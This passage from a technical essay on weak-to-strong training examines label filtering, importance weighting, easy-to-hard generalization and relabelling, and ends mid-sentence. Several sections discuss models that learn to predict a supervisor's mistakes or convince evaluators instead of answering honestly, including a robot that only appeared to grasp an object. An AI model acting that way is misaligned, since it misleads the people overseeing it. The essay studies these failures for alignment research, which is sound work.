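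In the pool, that is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9 for easy problems and 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 for hard ones, so a hard problem has about 22% of the influence of an easy one before any filtering. The imperfect filter keeps 25% of hard problems and 86% of easy ones, a ratio of 29%. If errors are random, filtering may reduce the hard problems' influence by less than the raw counts suggest. Zhu, Liu and Liu nevertheless warn against simply dropping noisy examples, because the remaining set may be biased and the confusing examples may be the ones the student most needs.

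*Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Dynamic Distribution Calibration* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) responds to a similar concern by adding variety back. It calls the examples that such methods identify as clean "relatively monotonous", meaning that they cover only a small part of the full range. Its method models each class as a cloud of points in the network's internal features, widens the cloud, and draws artificial examples from it. This improved accuracy on several image datasets. But the artificial examples are based on the examples the method already has, so they can't supply a kind of problem that is missing altogether.

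In chess, the trust function favors easier puzzles, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found signs that its selection is narrower in another way too. For each retained puzzle, they calculated the direction in which training on it would push the student's last layer. These directions were more similar to one another for the trust function's puzzles than for those chosen by other methods. The researchers see this as an advantage that makes learning more stable and efficient. But a less varied set of puzzles could produce the same pattern, and would be a drawback on unusual positions.

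Losing some hard problems matters more than losing others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides the useful features of examples into easy patterns, which a weak supervisor can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. Some examples contain both. The supervisor can label these correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the same labels.

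A supervisor that recognises plain insults in film reviews but not irony will mislabel many purely ironic reviews. If an ironic review also calls the film boring, the supervisor will probably label it correctly, and a capable student can learn from it what irony looks like. In a simplified model, how well the student learns the hard pattern depends on the number of these overlapping examples, not on the total size of the dataset. With too few of them, the student may even do worse on easy problems.

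A model can therefore learn much more from one retained set than from another of the same size and label accuracy. To find overlapping examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside those on which the supervisor has low confidence, which they expect to contain only hard patterns. They then pick the confident examples whose internal features most resemble those set aside. A developer who deletes the low-confidence examples therefore loses information that is useful for choosing training data, even when their labels are worthless.

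A confidence filter can also discard many problems from a group whose labels are good. Suppose half the questions are in standard English and half are in a dialect, and the supervisor answers 90% of each correctly but is less confident about the dialect. If 80% of the standard questions and 30% of the dialect questions pass the threshold, the dialect's share of the training set falls from 50% to 27%. Measuring purity wouldn't reveal this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend research into whether trust filtering favours or suppresses particular demographic groups or viewpoints. So far, the evidence about difficulty is much stronger than the evidence about groups of people.

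### Importance weighting

The standard correction for a distorted mix is importance weighting. The developer counts each training example more or less heavily, according to

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_retained(x).

A problem twice as common in use as in the retained set gets a weight of 2. If L(x) is the student's loss on problem x, the weighted average over the retained set equals the ordinary average in use:

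Σ p_retained(x) w(x) L(x) = Σ p_use(x) L(x).

This works because p_retained(x) cancels. It requires that labels follow the same rule in the retained set as in use, and that every problem that occurs in use has some chance of being retained.

Suppose users bring the same mix of easy and hard problems as the original pool. The weights for the imperfectly filtered set are then:

| | Labels retained | Share of retained set | Share in use | Weight | Wrong labels |
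|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 688 | 93.2% | 80% | 0.86 | 4 |
| Hard | 50 | 6.8% | 20% | 2.95 | 20 |

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because more of it depends on a few examples. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For the 738 retained labels, the effective sample size is 738² / (688 × 0.86² + 50 × 2.95²), or about 578. The correction reduces precision about as much as discarding another 160 labels would.

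Giving hard problems more weight also raises the error rate from 3.3% to about 8.5% (0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 40%). The weights depend only on the problem, so a wrong label on a hard problem gets the same extra weight as a correct one.

If the problems in use are much harder than those in the pool, the effective sample size falls quickly and the weighted error rate rises quickly. With 80% hard problems in use, each hard label would need a weight of 11.8, the effective sample size would fall to about 78, and the weighted error rate would rise to 32%. A perfect filter would have left 880 correct labels, and restoring the original mix would reduce their effective number only to about 851 and add no errors.

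Giving the hard labels extra weight may still help the student if the errors in those labels are random. If all 20 errors come from one kind of trick question, the extra weight makes the student more likely to learn the supervisor's mistake.

### Where the filter keeps nothing

If a filter drops every hard problem, reweighting can't correct for the loss, because no weight can make a missing example affect training. The formula would divide 0.20 by zero.

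*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proved that importance weighting is sound when the support of the training data covers the support of the data in use. When the training data misses part of that support, the weighted training loss is always lower than the true loss in use, because it leaves out the missing part. A developer could therefore see the loss fall while the student does badly on the kinds of problems missing from its training data.

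They illustrate this with a two-by-two grid of squares. Points in the top-left square are red and those in the bottom-left are blue. The student trains on the left-hand squares and must then classify points in all four. In one version, the right-hand squares repeat the pattern, with red above blue. In the other, the colours on the right are reversed.

Both versions have the same training data and the same correct weights, which equal one half everywhere on the left. A student that extends the simplest boundary across the grid labels everything correctly in the first version but gets the whole right-hand side wrong in the second, which brings its overall accuracy down to 50%, no better than guessing.

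Their remedy requires a small set of correctly labelled examples from the setting of use. It sorts these into examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. It uses the first kind to weight the training data and trains the student directly on the second. In one test, the student learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Its large training set contained only the digits 0 to 3, but it also had two labelled examples of each digit from 0 to 9. The method generally beat ordinary importance weighting when tested on all ten digits. But a developer has no such examples for problems that nobody can label.

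Matching supports isn't always enough either, as Ben-David and Urner argued in 2012. A finite sample may miss most of what matters. If hard problems come in 10,000 equally common kinds, 50 retained examples cover at most 50 of them, even if every kind had a chance of being included. The student can succeed on the rest only if what it learns from the kinds it saw applies to the others.

### Adding a few true labels

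In their full method, Cheng and colleagues supplement their distilled examples with a few randomly chosen problems that the filter left out, and obtain true labels for them. They do this to restore the equal support that their first theorem requires. Random choice gives every kind of problem the filter left out some chance of being included.

The method then sets the weights by kernel mean matching, which avoids having to estimate how common each problem is. It describes each problem by a set of features Φ(x) and chooses weights βᵢ that make the following as small as possible:

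‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(xⱼ) ‖².

The first sum covers the m selected examples and the second covers all n problems in the original dataset. If length were the only feature, the method would choose weights that made the weighted average length of the selected problems equal the average length of all n problems. With a rich enough set of features, matching the averages also matches the overall mix of problems. The weights must average about 1, and none may exceed a fixed cap (1,000 in these experiments).

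A flawless version of this filter keeps only the 800 easy problems in the pool. A developer might then add 20 hard problems with true labels, each of which would need a weight of 8.2 to restore the original mix. The effective sample size would be only about 357, but all the labels would be correct.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets, image data from the UCI repository and handwritten sixes and eights from the US Postal Service (USPS). They flipped labels at random. The error rate varied between examples, up to a set maximum, and averaged about half that maximum. The student was a simple linear classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 1,000 trials.

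| Dataset | Maximum error rate | All noisy labels | All noisy labels, 20 corrected | Filtered set alone | Filtered set, 20 true labels, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Image | 30% | 79.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 | 81.0 |
| UCI Image | 40% | 74.7 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| UCI Image | 50% | 68.7 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| USPS | 30% | 87.0 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| USPS | 40% | 82.8 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
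| USPS | 50% | 77.7 | 78.1 | 82.2 | 83.2 |

On UCI Image at the highest noise level, filtering alone lowered accuracy by about four points. Adding 20 true labels and reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points. On USPS, filtering alone produced most of the gain.

The gap between the two datasets may come from how many examples lie close to the boundary between the classes. With clean labels, the same classifier scores 98% on the digits but only 83% on UCI Image. The image dataset therefore probably has many more doubtful examples for the filter to discard, and the classifier needs those examples to place the boundary correctly.

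Correcting 20 labels in the full noisy dataset raised accuracy by at most half a point in these tests, so true labels seem to help much more when they fill a gap left by a filter. But the full method adds the true labels and the weights together, and no experiment separates their effects.

These results assume that the developer knows the maximum error rates. With estimated rates, filtering alone did worse than training on all the noisy labels in all seven UCI Image settings. The full method still did better in all seven, reaching 74.5% at the highest noise level.

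Twenty true labels are easy to get when a person can recognise a digit at a glance. For the problems that motivate the proposal, each label might take a team of experts months, or be impossible to get. Because the problems are selected at random, the developer can't choose only those that people can solve.

### Weights in deep networks

Cheng and colleagues' linear classifier can't fit every example, so weighting the examples changes which ones it gets wrong. A large neural network can often fit its whole training set, and once it does, giving some examples more weight may change little.

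Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this effect in a range of networks. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one animal over the other by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings had no visible effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

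Weights may still work in the short training runs common for language models. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, also preserved some of the effect. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is, and neither has much to do with the mix of problems in use.

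These experiments weighted examples by class, not by difficulty, so they are only indirect evidence about restoring hard problems, but later work supports their main finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained it mathematically by the solutions that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to reach. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that over a limited number of training steps, the benefit of weights depends partly on how they affect the margin, the distance between the examples and the boundary. Fang and colleagues build on a method that re-estimates the weights throughout training from the network's changing features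 or losses, which makes weighting more practical for deep networks.

Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples did change the networks' predictions, and suggested doing this instead of weighting when the training set is large enough. To restore the original mix after the imperfect filter, a developer would keep all 50 hard labels and only 200 of the 688 easy ones. That would leave 250 labels with an error rate of about 8.5%, the same as in the weighted set.

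## From easy training problems to hard ones

Suppose a filter works perfectly, so that every retained label is correct. The student trains on the retained set and then faces everything users bring, including kinds of problem that the filter discarded. Its accuracy in use is

A = (1 − u) × A_like + u × A_unlike,

where u is the share of problems in use that are unlike anything in the retained set, A_like is the student's accuracy on the familiar problems, and A_unlike is its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

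A developer can measure A_like well. If the student gets 99% right on 10,000 retained problems that it didn't train on, A_like is probably within about 0.2 percentage points of 99%. But the test gives no information about A_unlike. If u is 30%, the familiar problems contribute 69.3 points to overall accuracy, and the unfamiliar ones can add from 0 to 30.

| What the student does on the unfamiliar 30% | Accuracy there | Overall accuracy |
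|---|---|---|
| Gets every problem wrong | 0% | 69.3% |
| Guesses at random on yes/no problems | 50% | 84.3% |
| Copies a supervisor who is right 60% of the time | 60% | 87.3% |
| Applies the true rule | 100% | 99.3% |

Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the 69.3-point figure more certain but leaves the range 30 points wide. Importance weighting doesn't narrow the range either, because it can only reweight the kinds of problems that already have labels.

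In the pool of 1,000, the two most natural rules, the true rule and the supervisor's rule, are at opposite ends of the accuracy range. Both match all 880 labels that a perfect label filter keeps. A student that learned the true rule would also get the 120 discarded problems right, for an overall accuracy of 100%, while one that learned the supervisor's rule would get them all wrong, for 88%.

### Why the retained labels cannot decide

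The two rules give the same answer to every retained problem, so any training loss that depends only on the answers is the same for both. Their scores are also the same on any retained problems the developer saves for testing.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge computer code. An engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. The model then has to judge code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both rules are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with these subtle flaws.

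They prove a general version of this. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any one of the models that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of one that reports its own best guess. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a model can learn them, simulating the evaluator becomes the only optimal policy, so errors that get past a filter make this problem worse.

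The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training methods reach some rules much more readily than others that fit the data equally well, so whether the proposal works depends on which of the two rules is easier for a real student to learn.

### Which rule is easier to learn

Part of Christiano's case for pessimism holds even with perfect filtering, because a system that already predicts people may still learn to imitate them more easily than to answer honestly. Changing the training loss may not help, because the system could learn to do whatever scores well under the new loss, and it would then answer badly wherever people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

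A summary posted under the essay suggests that a system might also translate what it knows into what a person would observe, then work out its answer from that. It would leave out anything that people couldn't see or have no concept for. The summary cites an experiment in which a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. A system that reasoned from what a viewer would see would report that the hand was holding the object, even if it had represented the hand's true position internally.

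The case for optimism is that answering honestly is a simpler rule than answering as the supervisor would. A pretrained model may already represent the right answer, so answering honestly only requires reporting it, whereas matching the supervisor also requires predicting where people go wrong. Christiano wrote that many of the optimistic machine-learning researchers he had met expected to find some strategy that would make sufficiently capable models answer honestly.

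That advantage shrinks if the model already predicts people's mistakes well. The model would then already have most of what it needs to follow the supervisor's rule, so the honest rule would no longer clearly be simpler.

### Checking against more expensive answers

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed testing this on a language model trained on plenty of English and French but few translations. Developers would train it to answer questions in English about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences, then ask it about the sentences' tone. Bilingual speakers could grade the answers. The model must already know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. If it answered badly, the most likely explanation would be that it hadn't learned to report what it knows.

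Christiano guessed that this plain version would fail. He thought it more likely to work if developers also penalised obviously irrelevant answers about tone, such as translating one word when asked whether the author is sad. That would leave only models that give truthful answers about tone and models that give convincing made-up ones. Since training already requires truthful answers about grammar and definitions, answering truthfully about tone as well might be the easiest behaviour to learn. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

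He also described a check for use in training. People answer some problems quickly and others carefully, with much more time and help. The developer trains the student on quick answers that are almost certainly right, then tests it on harder problems where the quick and careful answers differ. If the student fails, the developer starts over.

Such a test can be small. On yes/no problems where the quick answer is wrong and the careful one is right, a student that copies the quick labeller gets everything wrong and a capable honest student gets nearly everything right, so twenty problems would be enough to tell them apart. But a student that predicts what a careful person would say would also pass, and it would still go wrong on problems that careful people get wrong. Retraining until a student passes also takes a lot of compute, so Christiano looked for ways to make training favour honest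 answers from the start. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up based on work with Christiano, identified many problems with that plan and ways to patch some of them.

### Early experiments with correct labels

Researchers have studied a simpler version of the question by training students on easy problems with correct labels and testing them on hard ones. The best-known experiments used models from 2023, which are far weaker than today's.

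Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which rises when people fail to solve the puzzle and falls when they succeed. The researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except that only 25,000 were available for the lowest cutoff.

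Training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy across the whole test set, even with the 800 cutoff. The gains often extended well beyond the training range, to puzzles rated 1500 or more. On the hard puzzles, however, the students did about as well as they had before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. All the labels were correct, so the problem was in generalizing from easy puzzles to hard ones.

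The untuned models were a strong baseline because their pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher. The difficulty ratings were also imperfect, because they measured how hard people found the full sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first.

Language tasks don't come with difficulty ratings, so the researchers rated each example by the smallest model that could consistently answer it correctly. They then trained models on examples up to different difficulty cutoffs, keeping the number of examples the same each time. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, although small models became less accurate again once the examples were too hard for them. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

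In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged which question in each pair was easier, and students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did very well on harder ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra text made them easier for small models. If many of the questions rated easy were really hard, the test required less generalization from easy questions to hard ones.

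### Recovering the gap

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reported the most encouraging results of this period. It compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training examples at all. Its main measure was

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

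Suppose the untrained model gets 50% of the hard questions right, training on hard questions raises this to 60%, and training on easy ones raises it to 58%. Easy training then recovers 80% of the 10-point gap. This percentage does not measure how large the gap is. In this example, the model trained on easy questions would still get 42% of the hard ones wrong.

The researchers defined difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on people. Four of the comparisons were:

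| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (science, maths and computing) | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

The main experiments used Llama-2-70B with eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. Other training methods, which used 160 examples, gave broadly similar results, although one was weaker on GSM8K.

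Hase and colleagues suggested that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that this works in much the same way for easy and hard questions. They checked whether the examples merely showed the model how to format an answer. Trivially simple examples in the same format didn't work as well, so the content of the examples seems to matter too.

They also tested whether it helps to give up hard problems for cleaner labels, as filtering does. On MMLU, students trained on high-school questions with 10% wrong labels did better on college questions than students trained on college questions with 20% wrong labels. In another test, they assumed that labeling a hard question costs twice as much as labeling an easy one. For the same budget, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

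The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, worked examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, while examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

These results are less reassuring about problems that nobody can label, for two reasons. The researchers couldn't rule out that the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data. They also needed correct answers to grade the students, so every test question was one that people could answer. Burns and colleagues had a similar concern about their own experiments. Pretraining text contains many examples of people solving problems like the ones they tested, but may contain none of anyone solving problems beyond human ability, and knowledge of how to solve those may be harder to draw out of a model.

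### Results that depend on the training method

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used human supervision on the three easier levels of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems, and tested models on the two harder levels. Models trained to write solutions to easy problems did not necessarily do well on hard ones. Reward models, which only score solutions, generalized better. With reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, easy problems alone could give better results than problems of every level.

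*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found a similar difference between methods. It trained Qwen models on 802 problems up to a set level of complexity and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning helped on the harder problems, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best. This is a concern for Christiano's version of the proposal, which uses supervised learning on the reliable answers.

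Harder problems may also differ from easy ones in ways other than difficulty. In the same study, training helped very little or even hurt performance when the procedures appeared in a different representation. A student could therefore handle a longer version of a familiar task but fail on an unfamiliar one.

### Ten levels of difficulty

A finer-grained test appeared in November 2025. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that earlier studies had relied too much on people's ideas of difficulty and had divided problems too coarsely. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In their version, the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question with difficulty β is

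P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the right and wrong answers.

The researchers did this for six datasets, each with results from more than 4,000 models. They split each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

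The students did best on groups next to the one they had trained on, and worse as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group improved on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the difference was large, some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

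The pattern varied between datasets. Training made almost no difference on ARC, whichever difficulty group the model was trained on. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate gains across levels of difficulty, but Llama models mostly didn't. Training on hard problems was also risky, since models trained on the hardest groups of BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, got worse at easy questions. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gains didn't extend any further across difficulty levels.

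### Why the results differ

The two studies asked somewhat different questions.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty according to | Mostly people | Thousands of language models |
| Levels | Easy, medium and hard | Ten |
| Main training method | Up to ten examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning all parameters |
| Models | Mainly a base model | Models already trained to follow instructions |
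| Measure | Share of the gain from hard training | Gain over the untuned model |

The definition of difficulty probably matters most. Kordi and colleagues found little connection between what people and models find hard. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, and on MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. A training set that people call easy may therefore include many problems that are hard for models, which would make the difference in difficulty between the training and test sets smaller than it looks.

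The definition of difficulty a developer should use depends on the supervisor. When people supply the labels, the retained set contains problems that are easy for people. Some of those will be hard for the student, so the ten-group test may be too pessimistic. When a weaker language model supplies the labels, the retained set will probably resemble the easy groups in Kordi and colleagues' study, so their results are a better guide.

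The results also look further apart than they are because the studies use different measures. Training on easy questions can recover 90% of the gap and still add only a point or two of accuracy, if training on hard questions adds little more. Models that have already learned to follow instructions may gain less from any extra examples.

Some of the weak results may also be due to small training sets. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions, and a tenth of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, is about 76. Fine-tuning every parameter on so few examples for five passes can easily damage a model. But a tenth of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200 questions, and performance on it also declined with distance. Small training sets are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

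More recent work on other training methods also favours a mix of difficulties. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. Students trained only on grade-school maths or only on extremely hard maths generally did worse than those trained on a more varied collection. A strict filter pushes the training set towards a single level of difficulty.

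### Features that stand out more than truth

A model trained only on correct labels can also learn a rule based on features other than truth. Canavan and colleagues tested an easy-to-hard method that used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's hidden states. They trained the probe on correctly labelled number comparisons, tested it on much harder material, and compared it with several methods that use no labels.

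In one test, the probe and the other methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one solution, chosen at random. When the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The character's agreement was probably the most salient feature for the model.

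A test on political statements was more worrying. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from all the methods except one group of combined probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The probe had learned only from arithmetic comparisons. A developer could have checked every label and found no errors, but the comparisons have no political leaning, so they could not have taught the probe to ignore it.

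Easy labels did help in another test, where the task was to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75. The probe didn't use those examples, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. Its AUC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

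These experiments don't cover the full proposal. The probe learned from a single, very narrow kind of easy problem, and the researchers didn't fine-tune whole models. A varied set of retained problems would probably rule out more of the wrong features, but only those that sometimes conflict with the truth in that set. A developer may not know which features will matter in the hard problems.

### Questions with no factual answer

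Some discarded problems, such as questions of taste or value, have no correct answer. Without them, every question in the training set has a definite answer, so the student sees no examples of when to be unsure.

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what society ought to do. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between. The researchers measured what share of the total spread in scores came from the maths. This share would be about 50% for a method equally confident about maths and politics, and much higher for one confident only about maths.

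Every method scored below 60%, including the probe trained on easy comparisons, even though some methods separated right from wrong maths solutions with an AUC above 0.8. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), adds that methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the maths. One method that used no labels marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

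The mixture was artificial, and some methods did badly because they learned to tell maths from politics instead of true from false. The result is still a problem for any developer planning to use the student's confidence to decide when to trust it on hard problems. A student can be good at ranking answers to maths questions while its confidence gives no sign that another question has no factual answer.

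### Success that nobody can confirm

In all these experiments, researchers had correct answers to the hard problems, so they could see when a student failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that a developer without such answers may not notice a failure until it does serious damage. Their example is a system that looks for other AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) develops this objection for AI systems that do alignment research. It distinguishes the true task, which developers want the system to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, while the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

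A system could become excellent at the proxy but remain poor at the true task. For example, if the existing tests measure honesty badly, learning to predict their results teaches the system little about honesty. Developers would have to grade the system's new experiments to find out whether the skill carries over, but they chose the proxy because they couldn't grade such experiments reliably.

Success on other tasks without clear rules isn't much reassurance. Language models write well, for example, although nobody can state exactly what good writing is. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can recognise good writing and can therefore train models on it directly. They are concerned with tasks where human judgement is consistently wrong, so that good performance and convincing errors get the same marks.

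The argument applies most strongly where mistakes stay hidden or do harm before anyone finds them. For example, a student that judges whether a powerful AI system is safe to release may get no correction until after the release.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict when success on a proxy will carry over to the true task, or find better ways to evaluate the true task. To study both approaches, they propose using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. A non-expert could then act as the supervisor, and the expert's judgement or the known solution would show whether the student has surpassed the supervisor or only learned to convince them. These tests can cover much harder problems than school science, but only problems that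 someone has managed to solve or judge.

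## Extending reliable labels to harder problems

A strict filter discards most of the hard problems. Cheng and colleagues filled part of that gap with true labels for a few randomly chosen problems, but a developer can't do this when nobody knows the answers. In other methods, the developer tries to get better labels from the student, asks people for something easier than a full answer, or keeps the doubtful labels and changes what the student learns from them.

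### Relabelling by the student

A student trained on reliable labels may become more accurate than its supervisor and could then label problems the supervisor found too hard. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage procedure based on this idea.

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, reasoning step by step. The most common answer becomes the label, and its share of the ten answers is the reliability score.
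2. The student trains on the labels that reach a threshold.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times, and a similar filter keeps its most consistent answers.
4. A fresh copy of the original student trains on both sets of labels together.

The researchers used about 7,000 training questions from GSM8K and 6,000 from MATH. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B supervised DeepSeek 67B. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

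| Student and test | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Filtered labels and relabelled questions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

The last column and the 27.2% are calculated from the paper's figures for the share of the performance gap recovered. The paper's text gives 18.2% instead of 27.2%, but 18.2% doesn't match those figures.

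Most of the improvement came from the first filter. Relabelling added 0.6 to 1.8 points. On MATH, which had 500 test questions, the gain was only three or four more correct answers. The GSM8K evidence is stronger because relabelling improved the Llama student's score by 0.7 to 1.9 points at all four first-stage thresholds tested.

Relabelling also brought back hard questions, returning the mix close to the original. Raising the first threshold had lowered the average difficulty of the retained questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%.

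The second filter was necessary. When the researchers added all the student's answers unfiltered, the Llama student's GSM8K accuracy fell at three of the four thresholds and stayed the same at the other. A second round of relabelling, tested only with DeepSeek, helped at just one of three thresholds on each dataset. The best threshold was 100% agreement on GSM8K but 30% on MATH, and a developer without correct answers would have had no obvious way to tell which threshold was best.

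The second filter checks only whether the student is consistent. The imperfect filter discarded 262 labels from the pool of 1,000, and 96 of those were wrong. A student that had learned the true rule would correct all 96, but one that had learned the supervisor's rule would repeat all 96 errors every time, so they would pass the second filter. Relabelling therefore strengthens whichever rule the student learned in the first stage.

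### Chains of teachers

Uzunoğlu and colleagues extended this idea to a series of increasingly large models. The smallest Qwen3 model labelled chess puzzles. A trust function, which scores each label using the supervisor's hidden state, then selected the labels for training a larger student. That student became the supervisor for the next model, up to the 14B model. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles.

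| Source of labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| 8B model, filtered | | | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The 14B model scored 4.1 points higher at the end of the filtered chain than when the smallest model taught it directly. About half of that gain may come from having a larger final teacher, since the 14B model reached 46.1% when the 8B model taught it without the earlier links. The filter mattered much more than the chain. Without the filter, the chain raised the 14B model's score by only one point.

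The chain also did better than training on the same number of true labels, 48.2% to 40.0%, but it still depended on true labels. The trust functions were trained on puzzles with known answers from the same Lichess collection. Each trust function uses the hidden states of one particular model, so each new teacher needs its own. Weak teachers also needed brief tuning on 10,000 labelled puzzles, because untuned models often failed to produce a valid move.

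The models in the chain got larger, but the puzzles came from the same source throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a chain can reach problems too hard for anyone to label.

### How errors build up along a chain

If each teacher passes its mistakes to the next, a long chain could end up worse than a single step. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analysed a similar process called gradual self-training. A classifier learns from correctly labelled examples, then labels a batch of slightly different ones. A new classifier learns from those labels and labels the next batch. If each batch differs only slightly from the last, most examples stay on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, so most of the new labels are right.

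One of their tests used American high-school yearbook photographs, labelled by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, while working gradually through the decades in between raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the gradual method reached 88%, compared with 33% for direct self-training.

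For linear classifiers, they proved a limit on how much worse things can get in one step:

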